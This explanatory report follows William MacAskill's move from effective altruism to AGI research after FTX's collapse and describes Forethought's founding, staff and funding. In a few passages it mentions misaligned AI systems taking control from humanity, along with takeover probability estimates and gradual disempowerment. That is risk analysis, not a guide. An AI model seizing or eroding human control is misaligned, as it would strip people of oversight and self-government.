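# William MacAskill's decision to focus on AGI and the founding of Forethought

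## MacAskill's work and his view of AI before 2023

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher who helped start effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, he gave up most of his roles in EA organisations and turned to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats skilled people across most intellectual tasks. That research led to the founding of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the challenges of very fast AI progress, in mid-2024.

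Before Forethought, MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford and wrote *Doing Good Better*, *Moral Uncertainty* and *What We Owe the Future*. Forethought's staff page *William MacAskill* also lists four organisations he co-founded: Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity; 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact; the Centre for Effective Altruism; and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The first three had together moved over $300 million to charities by April 2024, according to the notes to Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with him, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024).

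Much of MacAskill's philosophy concerns longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists took an interest in AI early because AGI might determine how that entire future goes. AGI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities grow very rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. Whether that goes well depends partly on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their designers intend, closely enough to avoid catastrophe. If alignment fails, misaligned systems could take control from humanity, an outcome known as AI takeover. MacAskill took all this seriously, but for several years he argued in print against a conclusion that many of his colleagues drew from it, that the present is the decisive moment in history.

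### The hinge-of-history argument

The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill first disputed the idea on 3 September 2019 in an EA Forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast the following January, in Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020), and then rewrote the post as an academic paper. MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) began as a working paper in September 2020, and Oxford University Press published it in 2022 as a chapter in a book on Parfit's legacy.

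MacAskill called one century more "influential" than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living in it, provided the recipient spends it on direct work rather than investing it. A time's influence therefore depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. A hunter-gatherer who could have altered the entire human future and had no way of knowing it lived at a pivotal time, but not an influential one.

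Two views of the future suggest that we live at the hinge of history, the most influential time ever. On the Time of Perils view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now because humanity has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to refrain, and the risk will fall later. MacAskill associated the other, the Value Lock-In view, with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence. On this view, an AI that can improve itself becomes more capable than all of humanity, perhaps within days or weeks, and its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then permanently determine the course of civilisation. The hinge argument was therefore about AGI from the start, and MacAskill argued that anyone who finds it hard to believe that this is the most influential time ever must also reject this account of superintelligence.

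His case begins with a prior, the probability to assign before looking at the evidence. In the 2019 post he gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. That chance alone gives an expected future of a million centuries, and if each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. Later centuries have less future left to influence, so he also tried spreading the probability over only the first tenth of that span, which gives one in 100,000. In March 2020 he corrected the wording to say that the prior is 1/*n* given that civilisation lasts *n* centuries. In the chapter he counted people instead. With a hundred trillion people still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million.

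Evidence often overturns a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet nobody doubts the order they see on the table. If the pack came out in perfect sequence, however, a faulty shuffle would be the likelier explanation. MacAskill thought the hinge claim was "fishy" in the same way, because faulty reasoning was a likelier explanation for it than its being true. Present events are more vivid than future ones, and people who want more action on extinction risk, among whom he counted himself, have a motive to find the risk high.

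He then asked how much evidence it would take to raise the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. This requires a Bayes factor of about 10,000, meaning evidence 10,000 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 is usually called "decisive". The arguments about superintelligence were informal and had faced few outside critics. A second argument gave a similar answer. If even one of the past hundred centuries would have looked like the hinge to the people living in it, then ours looking like the hinge provides a factor of at most 100, enough to reach 1 in 1,000. His final estimate in 2019 was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, an interval he called "very made-up and very unstable".

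The other main argument is an induction from the past, and it does not need the prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had no concept of expected value and thought slavery natural. Such a person would have done more good by passing money down to us than by trying to steer the far future. Much the same holds, MacAskill thought, for someone in 1990, before people became aware of the risks from AI. If influence has risen because knowledge has risen, and knowledge is still rising, then the most influential people are probably yet to be born. (The post has a third argument, that seeming to live at the hinge is a reason to suspect one lives in a simulation. He was reluctant to lean on it, and the chapter goes without it.)

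MacAskill thought economic growth was the strongest consideration against his view. The world economy was growing at around 3.5 per cent a year. Even at 2 per cent, after 10,000 years there would be 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so such growth cannot last and the period that has it is unusual. Fast growth also brings new inventions sooner, including any that could determine humanity's future. MacAskill replied that this argument applies to the next few centuries or millennia, not to this century in particular. He added that growth at the technological frontier already showed signs of slowing, and that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

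His views rested on what he called outside-view longtermism. The outside view forecasts from long-run trends and base rates, rather than from a model of the causes at work, as the inside view does. His best guess was that the future would continue the trends of the past. Those trends do not clearly support his position, though. Growth has sped up over the long run of history, and in the 2019 post he listed, without discussing it, the argument that extrapolating this acceleration puts the fastest growth ever in the fairly near future.

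MacAskill therefore argued that longtermists should invest their money unless the present offers exceptional opportunities, because they lose almost nothing by waiting two centuries out of a possible billion years. At a real return of 5 per cent, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return beats world growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy grows sevenfold. He counted recruiting and teaching like-minded people as investment, along with saving. In the post, he added that even a 0.1 per cent chance of living at the hinge might justify spending a good deal on the work that would be best if we were living at it. In the chapter, he wrote more firmly that impartial altruists "should generally be investing their resources".

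Some of MacAskill's own colleagues criticised the argument. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, proposed a different prior, which MacAskill considered a red herring. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) found unresolved ambiguities in the definition of influence and criticised both of the chapter's main arguments. A footnote in the chapter matters more for what came later. In it, MacAskill set aside the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in because it belongs in the discount rate, not in the measure of influence. That is reasonable, but a belief in near-term AGI would raise the discount rate and so weaken the case for long-term investment. If values may lock in within twenty years, a fund meant to grow for two hundred loses most of its purpose, however low the prior.

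### AI in *What We Owe the Future*

*What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's case for longtermism to a general audience, came out in August 2022 and reached the New York Times bestseller list in its first week, according to the newsletter Future Matters. In the book's online *End Notes*, he explained that his hinge paper opposed only the idea that this is the most influential time ever, and that the case for an "enormously influential" time was very strong. He had been more skeptical of this weaker claim in 2019, when he objected that even a place among the ten most influential times was extremely unlikely before considering the evidence.

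The same notes give his probabilities for this century, though he warned that he would probably disagree with several of them by publication. He put AI takeover at around 3 per cent and all other ways for civilisation to end at between 0.1 and 1 per cent in total, mostly from engineered pathogens, automated weapons and technologies not yet known. For the world economy, he gave 35 per cent to a slide towards stagnation, 30 per cent to faster growth than today's (perhaps driven by AI), 25 per cent to growth similar to today's and 10 per cent to a catastrophe that kills billions.

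So on his numbers, AI takeover was at least three times as likely as every other end of civilisation combined, but it was not his greatest concern. He gave value lock-in of any kind, good or bad, a chance of more than 10 per cent this century, and wrote that he was "comparatively much more concerned" by the lock-in of bad human values than by AI takeover. This was because he guessed that civilisation's continued survival was worth, in expectation, less than 1 per cent of the best future people could feasibly achieve, which left over a hundred times more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring survival. He also thought AI was the technology that might let one set of values last indefinitely. Even so, he felt better about building a movement that could act in decades' time than about work on AI policy "that is relevant only if artificial general intelligence comes soon".

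The forecaster Eli Lifland gave the sharpest response on AI. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), he inferred from the growth figures that MacAskill put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at about 33 per cent, and compared these numbers with his own and those of Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belonged to.

| By 2100 | MacAskill | Lifland | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | about 3% | 35% | 25% |
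| Transformative AI | about 33% (inferred) | 80% | 81% |
| Economic stagnation | 35% | 5% | 5% |

The figures in these columns are all estimates, and Lifland said that his own for takeover could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent on further reflection. Still, MacAskill thought transformative AI less than half as likely this century as the forecasters did, and takeover much less likely even if it came. Lifland also objected to the book's emphasis. It covers takeover after the entrenchment of values by human-controlled AI, and it treats takeover as a question of which civilisation continues rather than as a kind of extinction. MacAskill wrote "I just don't know" about whether to speed AI up or slow it down, partly because faster AI might prevent stagnation. He thanked Lifland for the criticism and said he was too overloaded to answer it fully.

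His other statements that year make AI look more central than the book does. Lifland quotes a forum comment in which MacAskill said that the median view among people working on existential risk, himself included, was that "the large majority of the risk comes from AI". He added that many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a tech-industry obsession or a doomsday cult. He also wrote that a version of the book for effective altruists would have contained "a lot more on AI". He described his priorities more broadly to general audiences. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), recorded that July, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that the priorities were to reduce the risk of extinction and promote good values. MacAskill was thus already concerned about AI before he turned to AGI, and what changed, for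 reasons he began to give publicly after 2022, was how urgent he considered it and how he spent his time.

### The Future Fund and the collapse of FTX

AI was also part of MacAskill's work for a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. They met in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student weighing up careers, and MacAskill was his first in-person contact with effective altruism. Bankman-Fried took up earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. He went on to build the trading firm Alameda Research and then FTX, which investors valued at $40 billion by the end of 2021. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that the plan was to give away about $100 million over the following year and many billions later. In January 2022, MacAskill tried out an unpaid, part-time advisory role at Bankman-Fried's foundation, and he kept it through the year.

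The work was mostly high-level strategy for the Future Fund, the branch of the foundation that aimed to reduce existential risks, such as deciding which projects to run, whom to hire, and how to divide money between AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. MacAskill also pushed for the name, because he thought it a mistake to tie a foundation's brand to a crypto company. The fund took AI risk seriously enough to offer prizes for arguments that would change its views on the subject. A commenter on Lifland's review pointed out that MacAskill's own estimates might qualify, since they implied a risk below the prize's 7 per cent threshold.

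In November 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet set off a rush of withdrawals that FTX could not meet. It filed for bankruptcy, and more than a million people could not get their money out. Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year after the collapse. When FTX collapsed, MacAskill was an Oxford professor, the author of a three-month-old bestseller on longtermism, an adviser to FTX's Future Fund and a board member of Effective Ventures, the group of charities that legally housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. The last two roles put him on both sides of the relationship between FTX and Effective Ventures, which Effective Ventures then hired a law firm to investigate. During the inquiry, the charity firmly discouraged him from speaking publicly about FTX because anything a board member said might count as the charity's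 own statement. He spent a good part of 2023 writing and rewriting blog posts on the subject.

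## What MacAskill said about stepping back and turning to AGI

MacAskill explained his change of direction several times between June 2023 and October 2025. In 2023 and early 2024, his plans were still unsettled. By 2025 he was explaining a decision he had already made, and people tend to make past decisions sound more straightforward than they were.

### Leaving the Effective Ventures board in 2023

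In late June 2023, MacAskill published a forum post, *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*. He thought outsiders often mistook the EA movement for a single organisation, although it lacked an organisation's tight coordination and clear lines of responsibility. He was unsure of the remedy but leaned towards decentralisation, and wanted EA to be more like an academic field, such as analytic philosophy, which nobody runs. He planned to give up some of his authority and discourage people from deferring to him.

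He gave more detail in an accompanying note in *William_MacAskill's Quick takes*, his thread of short posts on the same forum. He said he would distance himself from the idea that he was "the face of" EA, and would leave the board of Effective Ventures UK after 11 years, once it had recruited more trustees. Over the next year he would study global priorities, "especially in light of the astonishing (and terrifying) developments in AI". One reader replied that this would suit his comparative advantage as a philosopher and looked forward to his views on AI. MacAskill agreed about the comparative advantage.

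MacAskill told readers he would remain "a" public proponent of EA, and that he would consider it a major success if EA had a couple more well-known figures in five years. He had been encouraging possible candidates, but the past year had increased the downsides of taking on the role, and many people were now focusing on AI.

MacAskill resigned from the board on 21 September 2023, without waiting for the new trustees. Since November 2022, he had been recused from all board business connected with FTX, which turned out to include many decisions only indirectly related to the collapse. With recruitment also slow, he saw little he could add by staying. The charity's announcement, *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* (lincolnq, 2023), gave the same reasons. Nick Beckstead, who had run Bankman-Fried's foundation, had left on 23 August after a similar recusal (Rose and lincolnq,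 2023, *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*). Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (2024) lists both dates in its annual accounts. One commenter on MacAskill's departure thought both men should have left sooner because of their conflicts of interest. FTX is enough to explain why MacAskill left the board, without AGI as a further reason.

He had not yet decided what to do instead. In his own announcement that day, he said he was researching ways to improve the long-term future other than preventing extinction and similar catastrophes. He was focusing on questions that would remain even if someone solved alignment, such as whether digital minds can have experiences. He was also trying to work out how much recent advances should change his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion within ten years. The options he listed for his next big project included deeper research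 on the ethics and governance of AI, but also a podcast or YouTube show, a book on effective giving and a book on evidence-based living. He hoped to choose by the end of the year. He also wrote that it had been the toughest year of his life, with his mental health at its worst in over a decade.

### Choosing AGI in early 2024

MacAskill announced his choice in another short forum post early in 2024. The post links to Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a series by the researcher Lukas Finnveden dated 3 January, and advertises a job with an 11 February deadline, so he wrote it between those dates. Because of economic models and recent advances in AI, he had come to think that centuries' worth of technological progress might well happen within months or years, and that this could occur in the next decade. Humanity would then face what he called grand challenges, developments that force important,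 hard-to-reverse decisions.

He had done a little exploratory research on these questions over the previous year. He now planned to focus on them for six months, with a view to making them his main work for several years. He was most interested in the rights of digital beings, the governance of resources in space and, above all, how to maintain good collective decision-making while everything else sped up. He planned to give this research 80 per cent of his time and spend the rest supporting people and organisations in EA, for example through fundraising and advice. He did not expect to sit on EA boards or take much part in running organisations for some time, because he wanted to concentrate on what he did best. He does not mention FTX in the post.

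MacAskill thought the trial might lead to books, policy papers or research institutes. That February, the Forethought Foundation, the global priorities research organisation he directed, advertised for an assistant whose future role was just as open. The assistant might become a research fellow on the governance of artificial superintelligence, a general manager if the main output was to be a book, or a chief of staff if MacAskill and his colleagues decided to form a new institute. So a few months before Forethought began, he had settled on the subject but had not yet decided to found an organisation to study it.

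### The FTX interviews of April 2024

MacAskill then discussed FTX at length in two podcasts, both recorded in March. The writer Sam Harris released *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024) on 1 April, and Clearer Thinking released its interview on 16 April. Two days later, in *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) explained why he had waited so long. His own lawyers had advised him not to speak, on the general principle that people who talk about ongoing cases often regret it. By March 2023 he was ready to publish a post anyway, but the law firm Mintz had begun its investigation for Effective Ventures. As he remembered it, the firm said his draft was right on the line where it would consider resigning, because his public statements might influence other witnesses. Mintz had finished its report by December 2023, but even in April 2024 he still worried that a careless remark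 could set off lawsuits against himself or others. He therefore had legal reasons to write little about FTX, so its absence from his early 2024 plan is weak evidence that it didn't influence him.

He told Clearer Thinking that one of his failings was to take on too many roles at once. When FTX fell, he was also the closest thing EA had to a spokesperson, and that role and his positions at Effective Ventures and the Future Fund each made the others harder to perform. He said he would be "much more focused" in future and would stay off boards for a while. He had found his recusal painful, and compared it to watching his child on fire from behind a screen. At the time, he thought there was a roughly 20 per cent chance that the scandal would end EA, but by spring 2024 he was much more optimistic.

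Some of his discomfort predated the collapse. The launch of *What We Owe the Future* in 2022 had made him more of a figurehead than he expected. People lobbied him, and he felt pressure to hold certain beliefs and avoid others. He said, for example, that he would have liked to ask openly whether people's alignment work was actually helping, but felt that doing so would turn a lobby against him. He had come to EA to think things through from first principles, and felt he had lost some of that freedom. Giving up the role may have made it easier for him to argue, as he soon did, that EA should put more effort into problems other than alignment.

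In the interview, MacAskill also drew his most direct link between FTX and AI. He had concluded from the fraud that oversight and incentives are a better safeguard than trying to pick people of good character. He thought the same applied to AI companies, though some of his peers mainly hoped that the right people would run them. He said he hoped to spend the coming years helping to design better governance for AI. FTX may have shaped how he approached AI, even if it was not why he chose to work on it.

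MacAskill said that questions such as the moral status of AI systems would need answers even if technology kept advancing at its usual pace, though explosive growth would make them much more urgent. He thought such growth was unusually likely over the next 10 or 15 years because investment in AI was rising so fast. He thought the best objection to his plan was that he might do more good by working directly on one danger, such as dictatorship, than on decision-making in general. He also said EA should not become "synonymous with concern about AI", which would be an enormous loss, especially if transformative AI turned out to be far off or never came.

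He left his Oxford post the same year. Clearer Thinking still introduced him as an associate professor in April. On his website, MacAskill dates the position from 2015 to 2024 and gives no reason for leaving.

### Looking back in 2025

MacAskill explained the change most fully on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode recorded on 7 February 2025 and released that March. By then he called his field AGI preparedness, meaning work on the whole range of grand challenges, not just alignment. The main reason he gave for the move was the speed of AI progress. He now took seriously the possibility of AGI within three to five years, and even more seriously the possibility that an intelligence explosion would soon follow.

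Another reason was the influence of early work on misaligned AI. In 2012 and 2013, MacAskill had attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He found them frustrating because the ideas seemed "pie-in-the-sky" and unlikely to have much effect. But those ideas went on to shape the entire debate, often among people who did not know where they came from, and he hoped early research on other neglected problems could do the same. He also thought the work suited him because it was messy and broad, and a background in ethics helped. He had already agreed with this last reason in June 2023.

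The host, Rob Wiblin, then asked about MacAskill's old argument that the present is unlikely to be the most influential time in history. MacAskill had based it on the outside view, which means reasoning from long-run trends. He said he had since been comparing the outside view's predictions with those of the inside view, which means reasoning from causes. He thought the inside view, at least as certain people in and around his community practised it, had "consistently had the right answer". His examples were the spread of COVID-19, the date of the vaccine, the growth of solar power, and AI progress from scaling models.

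He said he kept this tally "informally" and wished he had been more formal. This is a serious weakness, because without a list of forecasts written down in advance, nobody can tell how many inside-view predictions failed, or whether he would have credited the same people before the results were in. All four of his examples were successes. Three of them also involve rapid growth that continued, so they may show only that exponential trends are worth taking seriously. He left out FTX, from which he had drawn something closer to the opposite lesson. In April 2024 he said fraud was much more common than he had assumed, citing an analysis that found it at 1 or 2 per cent of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He had also resolved to assume that people in EA were about average in integrity unless he had good evidence otherwise. Both are outside-view corrections to a judgement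 he had based on knowing the people involved.

MacAskill said he had been making the comparison since writing the essay in 2017, but he published it in September 2019. He may have been thinking of an earlier draft, but it is unclear when he began the comparison. He also volunteered that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his new views.

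He also had evidence besides the tally. AI systems were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency were growing quickly. He also argued that AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress towards AGI. This last point is a better answer to his old essay than the tally, because it gives a specific reason to think the present is unusual. It can also be checked against investment figures.

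In October 2025, MacAskill extended the argument from his own career to the whole movement. In an EA Forum essay based on a memo for a meeting of EA leaders, he argued that EA should help make the transition to a post-AGI society go well. He rejected the common views that EA was a relic that could safely fade away and that it should return to its classic causes, such as global health and animal welfare. He suggested that perhaps 30 per cent or more of what EA courses teach, and half of EA's online debate, should concern this transition or the neglected problems it raises. He also suggested that about 15 per cent of people in EA should work mainly on causes outside the established ones for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. This goes well beyond what he told Clearer Thinking eighteen months earlier but does not contradict it, since he still wanted EA to keep its other causes and to be ready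 for AGI to arrive late.

He also objected to the idea that he had switched from EA to AI. He said he was applying the same principles to a world that had changed, and that he would reconsider his focus after about five years. He complained that since FTX, people in EA had thought too much about its brand and too little about which ideas were true and important. He had felt a pressure much like this as a figurehead in 2022, and could now criticise it without speaking for any of the organisations concerned.

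### FTX or AI progress?

These statements support two explanations of the change. MacAskill may have left his old life and turned to AGI because FTX collapsed, or he may have turned to AGI because of progress in AI and would have done so anyway. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only 19 days later, on 30 November.

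The case that MacAskill turned to AGI to get away from EA rests on his recusal, his regret at holding too many roles and his decision to avoid boards. These explain why he had time for something new, but do much less to explain why he spent it on AGI. In September 2023, at the end of what he called his toughest year, he was still considering a podcast and a book on effective giving. Either would have kept him in public as an advocate for EA, so he probably wouldn't have considered them if his main aim had been to escape the movement.

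Evidence from the time better supports the pull toward AGI. MacAskill cited AI progress in June 2023, was reassessing the chance of an intelligence explosion that September, and made it the basis of his plan in early 2024, so he did not invent this reason afterwards. But in 2025 he gave a stronger version than the one he had acted on, citing the possibility of AGI within three to five years. When he chose the subject, he was talking about the next decade, and in April 2024 about the next 10 or 15 years. The shorter timeline is a good reason for him to have continued, but it does not appear in his earlier explanations of why he began.

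His interest in problems beyond alignment predates both events. He had already written in 2022 that he worried more about bad human values being permanently locked in than about AI takeover. AI progress gave him a reason to work on such problems immediately. Most plausibly, FTX's collapse freed him from his other commitments and AI progress determined how he used the time, though the collapse probably also made him keener on research and on questions of governance.

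No one can tell from MacAskill's own account what he would have done if FTX had survived. He might have kept advising a fund that planned to give away billions, and come to the same questions by deciding which AI projects to support. He might equally have stayed too busy to study them. He also had reasons to prefer AI progress as the explanation, since it carried less legal risk and reflected better on him than a retreat from scandal. That explanation may still be true, but an outsider would need private notes from 2022 and 2023, or colleagues' recollections, to judge how much each cause contributed.

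## What the records show about Forethought's founding and growth

Forethought's predecessor was the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill founded in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry describes it as a research centre that worked closely with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. By 2023, the Foundation was one of about ten projects that were legally part of Effective Ventures UK, the charity whose board MacAskill left that September.

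Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) states that during that year Forethought explored how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI and then made this its central focus. Forethought also recruited staff, including a new executive director, and drafted a research agenda. MacAskill was still undecided between a book and a new institute in February 2024, so he and his colleagues probably chose the institute between then and the end of June. The trustees finished their report after mid-November 2024, months after these events, and may have relied on Forethought's own description of its year. Their account matches Forethought's later statement that the new project started in mid-2024. According to that statement, the founders began with a large collection of shared documents and ran seminars to explore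 the ideas in them. These seminars led to the new organisation.

In November 2023, the trustees of Effective Ventures UK decided to move all of its projects into independent bodies within one to two years, and expected to close the charity afterwards. Forethought would therefore have needed a new legal entity even if it had never turned to AI. By February 2025, it had its own company. Forethought's *Privacy policy* (2025) gives its legal name as Forethought Research, a company limited by guarantee, which means it has members rather than shareholders.

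The new organisation kept the Foundation's legal and administrative arrangements to get started. It also kept MacAskill and the name, as the founders considered about 500 other names and liked none of them better. It ended the Foundation's fellowships and closed the Foundation's public presence. When a reader asked whether the Foundation still operated, Forethought replied that in most relevant senses it did not. The trustees describe one project that changed its subject, while Forethought describes a new team and a new project. Both descriptions are fair, because the trustees are describing the legal entity and Forethought is describing the people and their work.

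Forethought launched publicly on 11 March 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published the same day, set out the case for much of its agenda. The team had built up a backlog of research and planned to publish something every few days for several weeks. At the time, the team thought AI would most likely be doing most AI research within two to eight years.

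### The founders and early researchers

Forethought has four cofounders: Max Dalton, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Dalton, the director, previously ran the Centre for Effective Altruism and has worked as an executive coach. According to Forethought's *Max Dalton* page, he has a master's degree in economics, specialising in the economics of technological change. Davidson came from the Worldview Investigations team at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where he and his colleagues wrote influential reports on when advanced AI might arrive. Sidhu-Brar directs operations. According to Forethought's mid-2026 *Operations Associate / Manager* advert, he has done about six years of operations work in AI safety.

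MacAskill is a senior research fellow at Forethought and, as he planned in early 2024, does not run it. Forethought lists five articles by him published between 23 February and 24 April 2026, four of them written with colleagues.

Several researchers who were not founders wrote much of the early work. Fin Moorhouse wrote the launch paper with MacAskill. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, Moorhouse had studied philosophy at Cambridge and worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Three days after the launch, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* for speeding up the kinds of AI that could help people handle existential risks. Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar, another early researcher, were on the staff. By autumn 2025, a colleague was describing Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and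 Lukas Finnveden as affiliates and collaborators who were more involved than outsiders might realise. Ord had disputed MacAskill's hinge-of-history prior, and MacAskill had cited Finnveden's list of project ideas in his own plan.

### How Forethought set out to work

The founders modelled Forethought on the Future of Humanity Institute and the Worldview Investigations team. Both had worked on macrostrategy, which asks which large-scale questions about the future matter most and what to do about them. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, neither group still exists, and the Global Priorities Institute no longer exists either. Open Philanthropy had merged the Worldview Investigations team into another of its research teams.

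Forethought tells donors that this kind of research has a surprisingly strong record. It cites early work on AI risk by Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, which helped start much of the current effort to reduce that risk. It also argues that new ideas are now easier to put into practice because people already interested in them hold senior jobs in government and AI companies. The second argument is plausible, but the first rests on a few well-known successes, and a donor would also need to know how many similar projects failed.

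At launch, the founders planned to stay small and grow slowly, hiring from the handful of people with the best records on hard questions about the future of AI. They would write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, rather than work directly with policymakers. They wanted to judge ideas by their plausibility and importance, even if most people found them strange, because rapid progress could soon make ideas that sound like science fiction a practical concern. Senior researchers could choose their own questions and publish freely. Forethought's *Careers* page says the organisation has no house views and is happy for staff to publish work their colleagues strongly disagree with.

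Some of these disagreements were public from the start, including one about gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose control of society as AI takes over more of its functions. At the launch, a team member told a reader that Moorhouse and Davidson were fairly worried about it. The team member was less convinced that it deserved much work, partly because they thought people would probably see the danger coming and act.

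Staff also worried that they agreed too much. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, Vaintrob, writing as Lizka, thought most of Forethought's work relied on a narrow group of views about AI, with too much deference to them. In the same discussion, during a hiring round in autumn 2025, a recently hired research fellow feared that the organisation was "a bit of an echo chamber", and another staff member described it as six researchers "with fairly correlated views". MacAskill did not want applicants to see Forethought as "the Will MacAskill org". He listed disagreements within the team, including over the risk of AI takeover, pauses in AI development and rights for AIs.

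One colleague agreed with Vaintrob that most of the team held similar views, but said this was mostly not out of deference, and added that Vaintrob already supplied some of the missing variety. Another participant thought that hiring people with very different basic assumptions about AI would be frustrating and unproductive. A third participant's shortlist of desirable recruits included someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. The freedom to disagree therefore seems real, but people who doubt that AI will transform the world are unlikely to apply. The policy of having no house view covers what staff may publish, and does little by itself to widen the range of what they believe.

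### Money and size

When it launched, Forethought had enough money from two unnamed wealthy donors to continue at its existing size until about March 2026. It wanted another $1 million to $2 million to hire more easily, depend less on those donors and have two years of funding in hand. This suggests it was spending no more than about $2 million a year.

A reader asked why Forethought kept its donors' names secret, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI. On its *About us* page in late 2026, Forethought still said only that private individuals funded it. Forethought advises AI companies, so a donor with a large stake in one of them could gain or lose from its advice. This does not show that any donor has influenced the research, but outsiders cannot check without the names.

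By late 2025, Forethought was raising much more, and it reported on the funding platform Manifund that it had received $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out two possible budgets for 2026, the larger of which would pay for more researchers, fellowships and events.

| | Baseline | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | $4.1m | $5.1m |
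| Full-time equivalent staff | 12.93 | 16.02 |
| New money needed to last until June 2027 | $2.4m | $3.9m |

Each budget comes to just under $320,000 per full-time post, including programmes and overheads as well as pay. The baseline was probably at least double Forethought's spending at its launch. Forethought already had enough money to cover the baseline until mid-December 2026, so the $3.9 million it asked for would pay for faster growth and a longer reserve.

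Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was not on the list of funders, although it had been the main funder of the four earlier organisations that MacAskill co-founded. Its *Forethought Foundation* page shows that it had also given the old Foundation £278,488 for academic research on global priorities, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still endorsed the new Forethought. It could do so without Good Ventures' funding because it advises several donors, and Good Ventures decides for itself what to fund. In late 2025, Forethought told prospective donors that Coefficient was still keen to recommend it to others, but had recently confirmed that Forethought did not fit Good Ventures' preferences at the time. Forethought said it could not speak for Good Ventures' reasons. MacAskill attributed the lack of funding to Good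 Ventures' decision to support a narrower range of causes.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also makes grants through Manifund, independently confirmed part of this. When he asked Open Philanthropy and Longview about Forethought, both spoke well of it. He had invited Forethought to apply, and he gave it a grant because large donors seemed unlikely to fill its funding gap. But he had not read much of its work, and he thought his donation would make rapid growth more comfortable rather than rescue the organisation. His support is therefore better evidence of Forethought's good reputation among people he trusted than of the quality of its research.

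Forethought grew roughly as planned. According to the mid-2026 advert, it had a staff of 15 and a newly renovated office for 15 people in Trajan House, the Oxford building where Effective Ventures UK had its registered office. By late November, the staff page listed 14 people, nine of them in research roles, compared with six researchers a year earlier. All four founders were still there, as was Hadshar. Moorhouse and Vaintrob were no longer listed, although the Berkman Klein Center had introduced Moorhouse as a Forethought research fellow for an event that April. Vaintrob's absence is a loss by Forethought's own standards, because a colleague had singled out Vaintrob's views as a source of variety.

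The organisation had also become less sure that it would stay small. The advert mentions plans to pilot a programme to help people start projects based on Forethought's research. According to the advert, Forethought might stay small and focused, or it might expand its research or this programme. It might also spend far more on computing power so that AI could do some of the research. Forethought was still publishing in November, when Davidson discussed the limits on AI progress with his colleague James Tillman in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). On its baseline budget, Forethought would by then have spent nearly all the money it held a year earlier, so it has presumably raised more.

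### What Forethought says it has influenced

Forethought published more than 20 research papers in its first year. It says that these have already influenced career advice, AI companies and investment.

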